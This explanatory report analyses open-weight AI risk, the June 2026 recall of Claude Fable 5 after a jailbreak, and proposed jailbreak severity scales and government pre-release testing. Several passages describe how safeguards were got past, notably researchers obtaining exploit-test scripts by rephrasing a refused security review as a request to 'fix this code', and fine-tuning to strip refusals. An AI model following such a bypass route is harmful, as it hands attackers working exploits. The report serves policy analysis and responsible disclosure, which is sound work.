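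*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on dual-use biology. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did much worse on questions chosen to represent knowledge useful for biological weapons, but no worse on general tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker would, on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods that add safeguards after training.

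That is a strong result compared with refusals, which a little fine-tuning can remove. But the attack needs little computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this attack needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one high-end AI chip can do in less than a day. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as 2,000 long books, is a bigger obstacle. A state laboratory might have a suitable collection, but a lone extremist probably would not.

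Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its instructions, as *Deep Ignorance* found, so an agent that can search the web may find and use what its developer removed. The researchers recommend adding other defences, such as circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts on a forbidden subject. Users with the weights can attack that defence too, but combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone.

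Moonshot's filtering was harder to get right because exploit writing draws on the same understanding of memory, compilers and operating systems that a good programmer needs. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is largely in specialised documents, which a filter can find. Moonshot also filtered only the later training, by which time K3 had probably already learned a good deal about security, and K3's weights were public.

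*Deep Ignorance* studied a different subject and far smaller models, so its results can't show how long Moonshot's filtering would withstand retraining. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro gives a rough idea of what an attacker could recover, since its 90.5% score came from the data that Moonshot removed. Retraining a model with almost 3 trillion parameters takes a large cluster of chips and considerable skill. Because the gain would be 9.5 points, most attackers would do better to download DeepSeek's model.

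### Training a model for harm before publishing it

A developer can estimate the worst case by removing the model's refusals and training it to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, as it expects attackers to do, and then measuring the result. If even this version falls short of a dangerous threshold, the developer has a reason to release the weights that does not depend on safeguards.

OpenAI tested retrained versions of gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. It trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. By OpenAI's account, both versions performed worse than o3, its strongest closed model at the time, and neither reached the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. The biology version did slightly better than existing open models on some tests. OpenAI concluded that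 publishing the weights would not substantially advance what open models could do, and went ahead.

A test like this gives only a minimum for what attackers can achieve. OpenAI had a few months, but attackers can take as long as they like, while training methods improve and people build better tools to connect to the model. OpenAI probably had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, which partly makes up for this, but a cautious developer would still want the retrained model to fall well below the threshold.

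Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 after giving the model additional safety training. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. It does not say whether Meta tested a version retrained for harm. Strong safeguards help protect ordinary users from stumbling on dangerous material, but they do little to stop someone who intends to remove them, so an open model's score with its safeguards removed matters more.

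Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of cyber risk. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and that it then became better at building exploits than its designers had planned. Developers of open models do sometimes withhold or delay weights, but competitors' releases limit how much this achieves.

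### The case for open weights

Independent researchers can do things with a model's weights that they cannot do through a hosted service. They can read its activations, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Much of this work concerns safety, including how easily a model's refusals can be removed. Lambert argues that openness is the foundation of education and scientific progress, and that this also benefits safety in the long run. A closed developer could give selected researchers deeper access, but it would then be choosing who examines its models. But many experiments work just as well on a year-old model, so the research argument for releasing the newest one is weaker.

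Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to anyone, while Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days. The necessary hardware is becoming easier to get. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, far less hardware than Kimi K3 needs. But an attacker who runs the model locally gets the same privacy as the hospital, and no licence or technique can protect one without protecting the other.

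Open models also attract customers on price, because any company can host them and the hosts compete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much. Customers also told Amazon (2026), which published its Ergo model on December 1, that they want to adapt models with their own data. Most of them presumably want help with software or office work and would lose little if a developer could remove a model's attack skills, but K3.1 Pro illustrates how hard it is to do this without making the model worse at programming.

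The argument about dependence grew stronger in June, when Fable 5 disappeared for all its users within days of launch. A downloaded copy would have kept working. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model and released it in full. Lambert lists a more political reason, distrust of any one group governing such a powerful technology.

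But a firm that owns one model is still dependent if someone else has to build the next. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (October 2026), Lambert wrote that without two new American models, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open models better than the best Western one. A European firm that builds on Chinese models cannot lose the copies it has, but it relies on companies in one country to keep publishing, and any of them could do what Meta did with Muse Wonder. Some of Mozilla's other examples are also tiny, such as a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone. Publishing a model like that gives an attacker nothing, so its benefits are little help in deciding whether to publish the weights of a frontier model.

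The most persuasive reply to the case for openness is that most of these benefits are real but don't require immediate release. A hospital, a student or a small country gains nearly as much from a strong model published six months later, and the delay gives software companies time to fix flaws the model could be used to exploit. The delay most harms those who compete with users of the newest closed models and those who study dangers that only the strongest models pose.

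### How far open models trail

The gap between open and closed models also limits what closed developers can achieve, because however well Anthropic guards Fable, attackers will eventually be able to download a similar model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap. It takes the best open model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a measure of general ability, and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On December 3, the best open model was K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made just after a release will look small.

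Other methods give longer gaps.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
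| AISI | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and its earlier estimate was three months. The most important difference in the table is between public and private tests, which *How far behind are open models?* compared across 17 benchmarks. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so private tests are probably the better guide to new problems. In Amazon's results for Ergo, K3.1 Pro also did better against the closed Claude Opus 5.5 on a public test than on private ones. K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 to Opus 5.5's 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, but 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks that Amazon keeps private.

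General ability is also only an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm. A filtered model could match Fable 5.1 at office work and still be worse at writing exploits. There is less direct measurement of hacking skill, and the US government's estimate for Kimi K3 used only ExploitBench, which NIST gave as the reason for the estimate's greater uncertainty. These comparisons all leave out models that companies have not released, so the most advanced laboratories may be further ahead than the figures suggest.

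### What a delay is worth

If open models trail closed ones by some months, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities away from most attackers for about that long. A company that withholds its best model from everyone wastes much of that time, because defenders cannot use the model to find and repair flaws. Vetted access, as in Project Glasswing, allows some defenders to do this work.

How quickly defenders fix flaws matters at least as much as the length of the gap. In this example, which uses invented rates, defenders know about a set of flaws on the first day and fix a constant share of the remaining ones each month.

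| Time needed to fix half the remaining flaws | Still open after 3 months | Still open after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 71% | 40% |
| 12 months | 84% | 63% |

Defenders who need a year to fix half their flaws would gain more from faster repairs than from a longer delay. If they could fix half of the remaining flaws every month, a three-month delay would protect them better than an eight-month delay does at their present pace. Glasswing's low count of recorded fixes suggests that much of the software world is closer to the bottom row.

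Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3 took fixes that were visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from a victim. Software makers can leave attackers less time by shipping fixes faster, or by keeping them out of the public code until the update is ready.

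Closed developers may shorten the gap by releasing a model widely, because rivals can then train on its answers. Forkast reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. If the accusation is true, limiting Fable to a small group of vetted partners would have given Moonshot less to copy, and K3 might have come later or been weaker. The effect is hard to measure because Moonshot also has capable researchers and does its own training.

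Once an open model matches a closed one at a dangerous task, blocking that task on the closed model protects few people. Under Anthropic's categories of cyber use, a hospital's administrator should then get more help from Fable. But the developer has to establish that the open model is as good at that particular task, and a 93-day gap in general ability does not establish this.

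## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the grading of jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Here too, the main dispute was whether other models could already do the same thing. Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about how serious the reported jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic published a draft scale in July.

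### From launch to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

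Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose business from a recall. That makes its warning more credible than one from a company that only competes with Anthropic, although Amazon also develops its own models. Concern also came from other sources. CNAS mentions researchers at several other companies, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions another security researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model.

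At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the order as an "is-informed letter". The department uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Anthropic now needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or make them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models available.

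### Why an order about nationality shut out everyone

Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States, for example when an engineer in Texas shows restricted designs to a foreign colleague in the same office. This is called a deemed export. The June 12 order extended the idea to a hosted AI model. Reddie explains that it is unsettled whether the law allows this, because the model's weights stay on American servers and a foreign user receives only its answers.

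Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order, because an address shows roughly where a connection comes from but not the user's citizenship. If Anthropic had 40 million users in the United States and 5% of them were foreign nationals (both numbers are invented), two million people would still have had access that the order forbade. To find them, Anthropic would have had to check every user's passport or an equivalent document. It would also have had to ask each business customer about its staff and the people who used Fable 5 through its products. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

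Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few American organisations connected if it knew their staff well. Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably by showing a great many people how disruptive the order was. But violating export controls can be a crime, so a cautious lawyer would probably have recommended a complete shutdown anyway.

On June 26 Lutnick made the government's first concession, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. His letter listed the organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own. This avoided the problem of nationality, because Anthropic could check whether a customer was on the list but could not check the citizenship of everyone on the internet.

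As a result, the version with fewer safeguards came back before the public one. That order makes sense if the danger comes from unknown users, but little sense if it comes from any foreign national with access. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. It had been unavailable for almost 19 days, about six times as long as users had had access to it before the recall.

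Export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models, Reddie notes, because nobody can practically contain such models after publication. The government therefore used its strictest tool on a model whose developer could monitor users, repair safeguards and switch the model off, but it had no equivalent tool for models without any of these protections.

### The government's case

Officials gave only a brief public explanation. The administration attributed the jailbreak report to a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop reports. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. In effect, the government was accusing Anthropic of recklessly continuing to sell a model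 whose safeguards the company knew could be bypassed.

Critics of the order tended to judge it by what the jailbreak turned out to do. On June 12 officials knew that one technique worked, but they could not yet know its limits. Because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a technique that began by finding simple flaws might have gone on to find much harder ones. A suspension is also easier to reverse than a leaked exploit, since Anthropic can restore a model in a few weeks but nobody can take back an exploit that criminals already have.

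A government can reasonably suspend a model without being sure that it is dangerous. Suppose a two-week suspension costs Anthropic and its users $500 million, and a serious jailbreak would cause $10 billion of damage in that time. The suspension is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious. These figures are invented, and officials may have had no figures.

This defence is weak because the government had less disruptive options. It could have asked Anthropic to send every computer security request to Opus 4.8 while both sides tested the technique. Accountants and novelists could then have kept using Fable 5, which already handled almost all biology requests this way. Officials may have had a reason to reject such a compromise, but they have not given one.

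### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same day. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had so far supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and it described the flaws in a demonstration of the technique as few, minor and already known. It did not say until June 30 that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an exploit.

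Over the next two weeks, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models. Those that could identify the same flaws included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If the results are right, an attacker did not need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get this particular help.

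The comparison does not show how dangerous the technique was. If every model passes a test, the test is too easy to show what the strongest one can do. On harder code, the same technique might have produced nothing special or something that only Mythos 5 could match. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models. That is probably true of what the researchers reported, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and strongly wanted the recall to end.

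Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. The evidence for this is good. The government had not recalled GPT-5.5 after AISI found a universal jailbreak for it in April. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's own standards agency, NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). A government that demanded perfection would therefore never approve anything. (The proof establishes that a bypass always exists, which is compatible with its being extremely hard to find.)

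But the government had never stated the standard that Anthropic was attacking. Officials may have meant that a developer must not leave a known bypass open in a model with Mythos 5's abilities, which GPT-5.5 did not have. Most developers could accept that rule. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

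### What the Amazon researchers did

The best public description of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

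Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders find, repair and test flaws every day. But a test script can also help attackers. To show that a repair works, a programmer finds an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. An attacker could send that input to someone who has not installed the repair. Depending on the flaw, the input may only crash the program, or it may be a large part of a working exploit.

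She also argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She was partly right. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

Moussouris's objection to export controls draws on an earlier case. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

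Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter on June 15 asking the government to lift its restrictions on Fable 5. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results. Luta Security acknowledges that the colleagues who signed had not yet read the paper, so they are unlikely to have tested its examples. Their general claim about Mythos-class models also conflicts with Anthropic's results, in which Mythos 5 was ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test. Their claim that nobody had shown Fable 5's safeguards allowing anything of that kind was better supported.

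Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified. But he told CyberScoop that this decision lacked clear rules, and that the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic raised questions about its motive. There is no public proof that hostility played a part, though a government that acts against one company without publishing its evidence will have difficulty disproving that suspicion.

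Neither Amazon's paper nor any government assessment of it has been made public. There is also no published record of what officials told Anthropic before June 12, which would help show whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the repaired safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". That opinion of the original safeguards would make the recall harder to justify, but the public knows of it through Anthropic. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this in its announcement.

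### The draft severity scale

Just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

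| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or other public models give the same help | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

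Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if its output helps people who are already good at hacking. It is easy to weaponize if someone with no special talent for prompting language models can use it. If a jailbreak produces 50 supposed flaws, only two of them real, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

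A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further assessment, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which the grader may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it, such as that the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes worse when combined with another.

In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Anthropic's published examples range from CJS-0, for a jailbreak that yields a database attack found in common tutorials, to CJS-4, for a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks.

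Because the points are added, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 gets the same level as one with a gain of 4 if it scores three more points on the other axes. Yet a jailbreak that gives everybody slightly better phishing emails is a different problem from one that gives a single gang the work of a world-class expert. Multiplying the scores would reflect risk better in some ways, because a jailbreak does harm only if it offers something useful and somebody manages to use it. Anthropic's rule about zero gain works like multiplication, but only for one axis and only at zero. Adding is easier to explain, and a grader who considers the total too low can still raise the level.

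### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

In an appendix, Anthropic applies the scale to its example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, the flaw in logging software. Two of the three entries are set in December 2021, when the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that finds only Log4Shell scores zero for breadth, which lowers its total. The grader can still raise the level, because Anthropic counts an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

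The third entry describes the present, when the capability gain is zero. The assessment therefore stops at CJS-0, however widely the jailbreak is known.

The same steps can be used to grade the Amazon finding. The scores below are the author's estimates from the public facts, not Anthropic's or the government's.

| Axis | Public evidence | Author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero, or slightly above |
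| Breadth | Worked on several known and planted flaws, but on one kind of task | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompt was very simple, but the scripts took several manual steps | Middling |
| Discoverability | Programmers ask models to fix code all the time | High |

If the capability gain is zero, the finding is graded CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. A grader who did not trust Anthropic's comparison might give the capability gain one point. The other axes would then count, and the result would probably be low or medium, mainly because the technique is so easy to find. Neither result seems to justify withdrawing a model worldwide.

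The estimate depends almost entirely on capability gain, which is also the easiest axis to check, by giving the same code to several other models and comparing the answers. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match the capability in the report. If CAISI had run such a comparison before the order and published the result, the two sides would have had much less to argue about, though they would still have disagreed about what the technique might do on harder code. The scale has no score for this uncertainty, but a grader could raise the level because of it.

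### The alternative from CNAS

CNAS published its proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also uses four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. These partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, within one subject or across several |
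| How long a task can it sustain? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth, the most useful addition, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question and answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or hours of work by an AI agent. AISI's attack on Fable 5 started with single exchanges and reached agentic tasks days later, so its depth increased while the model stayed the same. Anthropic's graders could count this under breadth or capability gain, but two graders might count it differently.

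Anthropic's draft is more precise in other respects. CNAS has no points or levels, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity. They would probably agree that the Amazon finding unlocked little, because CNAS places already available capabilities at the low end.

The larger difference is over who decides. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. The agencies would then assess its severity, authorise publication when it is safe, and meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. CNAS says the response should depend on the severity, and could be a fix for the jailbreak, a broader correction to the safeguards, access only for people with verified identities, or an end to public access.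 In June the government went directly to an order that had the effect of ending public access.

### Who does the grading

The companies behind Anthropic's draft sell the models it would be used to grade. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, compares this to software vendors keeping their own system for scoring flaws. A low score spares a developer embarrassment and perhaps a recall. Amazon's involvement is a partial check, since its researchers' report led to the recall, but Amazon also earns money from Claude.

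The floor stops a developer from lowering the final level, but it offers less protection than it seems to because the developer's own staff may have scored the axes. A company that wants a low result can decide that some existing tool gives the same help, set the capability gain to zero and stop there. Outsiders could contest that decision only if they knew which tools the company had used for comparison and how well each had performed.

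Grading jailbreaks on discoverability also gives developers an incentive to bind researchers to secrecy, because a jailbreak scores lower while the researcher who found it keeps it secret. Secrecy reduces the risk for a time, but someone else can still find the same trick, especially if it is as ordinary as asking a model to fix some code.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how much the reporting of jailbreaks depends on developers' goodwill. After the recall, Anthropic set up a programme for cyber jailbreaks. It does not pay, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. In Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, participants must keep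 their findings secret even after the flaw is fixed, unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since biological weapons are hardly a smaller danger than hacking. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Both men have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work on it. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grade. Developers would publish how often they overrule the expert. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade all reports by one standard, notify every affected company at once and let researchers publish after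 a limited period. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

Experience in software security also suggests that relying on a single number is risky. The draft borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for repairs. But a score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US government has since replaced the scores with a method that accounts for such circumstances.

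The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on where it is used. The same technique does little damage in a shop's customer-service chatbot but could do a great deal in an agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic's four axes don't measure this, or whether criminals are already using the jailbreak, although Anthropic says it will begin to respond immediately if one is causing severe damage. Resilient Cyber would prefer an established body to maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws. This recommendation is not neutral either, because its author helped to found OWASP's own scoring project for AI.

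### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak's score can fall while the danger grows, because the baseline moves. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak in June that gives full access to Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits, and it scores CJS-4. In December, another company publishes the weights of a model with the same skill. If Anthropic has still not fixed the jailbreak, it now scores CJS-0. The score has dropped from the top of the scale to the bottom, even though attackers have more help than they had in June.

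A lower score is right for a developer deciding what to repair next, because closing the jailbreak would no longer keep much from anyone. But falling scores are not evidence that the public is safer. Governments would need a second score, measured against a fixed baseline, to track the total danger.

Anthropic's draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" in its comparison, but it is not obvious how to treat a rival's model that has its own safeguards. A careful grader would count only what that model does without a jailbreak, because otherwise developers could excuse a shared weakness by pointing to one another. Anthropic met this standard in June, when it said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass, but the draft would be stronger if it made the standard a requirement.

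An older scoring system treats wide reach in the opposite way, by raising a jailbreak's score. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of developers affected makes up 25% of the score and the share of models 15%. The range of subjects and the output make up 30% each. A technique that works on 20 of the 31 models 0DIN checks, including at least one from each of the five developers, gets about 3.5 points for reach, compared with about 0.7 for one that works only on a single developer's four models. 0DIN's method is better than Anthropic's for finding weaknesses that the whole industry shares, but worse for deciding whether one jailbreak gives attackers something new.

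In late November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. There is no clear sign that another large developer has adopted it or that a government uses it to decide when to act. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models that substantially advance the frontier. Officials may therefore learn of the next serious jailbreak before a launch, but they and Anthropic could still disagree about how serious it is.

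## What governments can require before and after a release

Ten days before the US government recalled Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order to let officials examine such models before release. Agencies had 60 days to design the procedure, so it did not exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the signing.

### The executive order of June 2

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to use classified tests of how good a model is at hacking to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that level, and a developer can ask for the decision while still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it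 to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come well before a public one. If the partners had the model to themselves for nine weeks, as Glasswing's did, officials would see it about three months before the public. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help make a biological weapon would not be covered.

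The order gives officials no power to stop a release. Under section 3(c), the procedure cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so a developer may still release a model after a bad result.

A nearly identical draft was almost signed in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the event. That draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

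In the invented example used with the earlier formula, a release brought $350 million a year after the cost of wrongful blocks and caused $100 million of expected harm. Suppose that a newer model replaces the released one on a fixed date a year later, so any delay for testing shortens its useful life. A 14-day delay is then worthwhile if the tests lead to repairs that reduce the harm by at least 10%. A 30-day delay requires a reduction of 22%, and a 90-day delay requires 82%. If officials test the model while the developer is still preparing the launch, there may be no delay.

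Companies face no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that those that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects voluntary arrangements with many participants to become a standard that everyone has to meet. It also points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, because the criteria are secret, and that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency.

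### What the government had set up by August

On August 3 the White House announced that it had met its deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It did invite AI companies to review the document (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September the framework was still secret (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

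Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills worry the agency most. But the agency could disclose who participates, how many models it has tested and how often a test led to a change without creating either risk. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell whether the programme has made any release safer.

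More is public about a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

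In December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and it leaves out Amazon and every Chinese developer.

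### Who could stop a release under the three bills

Three bills before Congress would turn parts of this into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
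| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who may stop a release | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what evidence | Evaluations by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations by independent organisations | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, against government standards |
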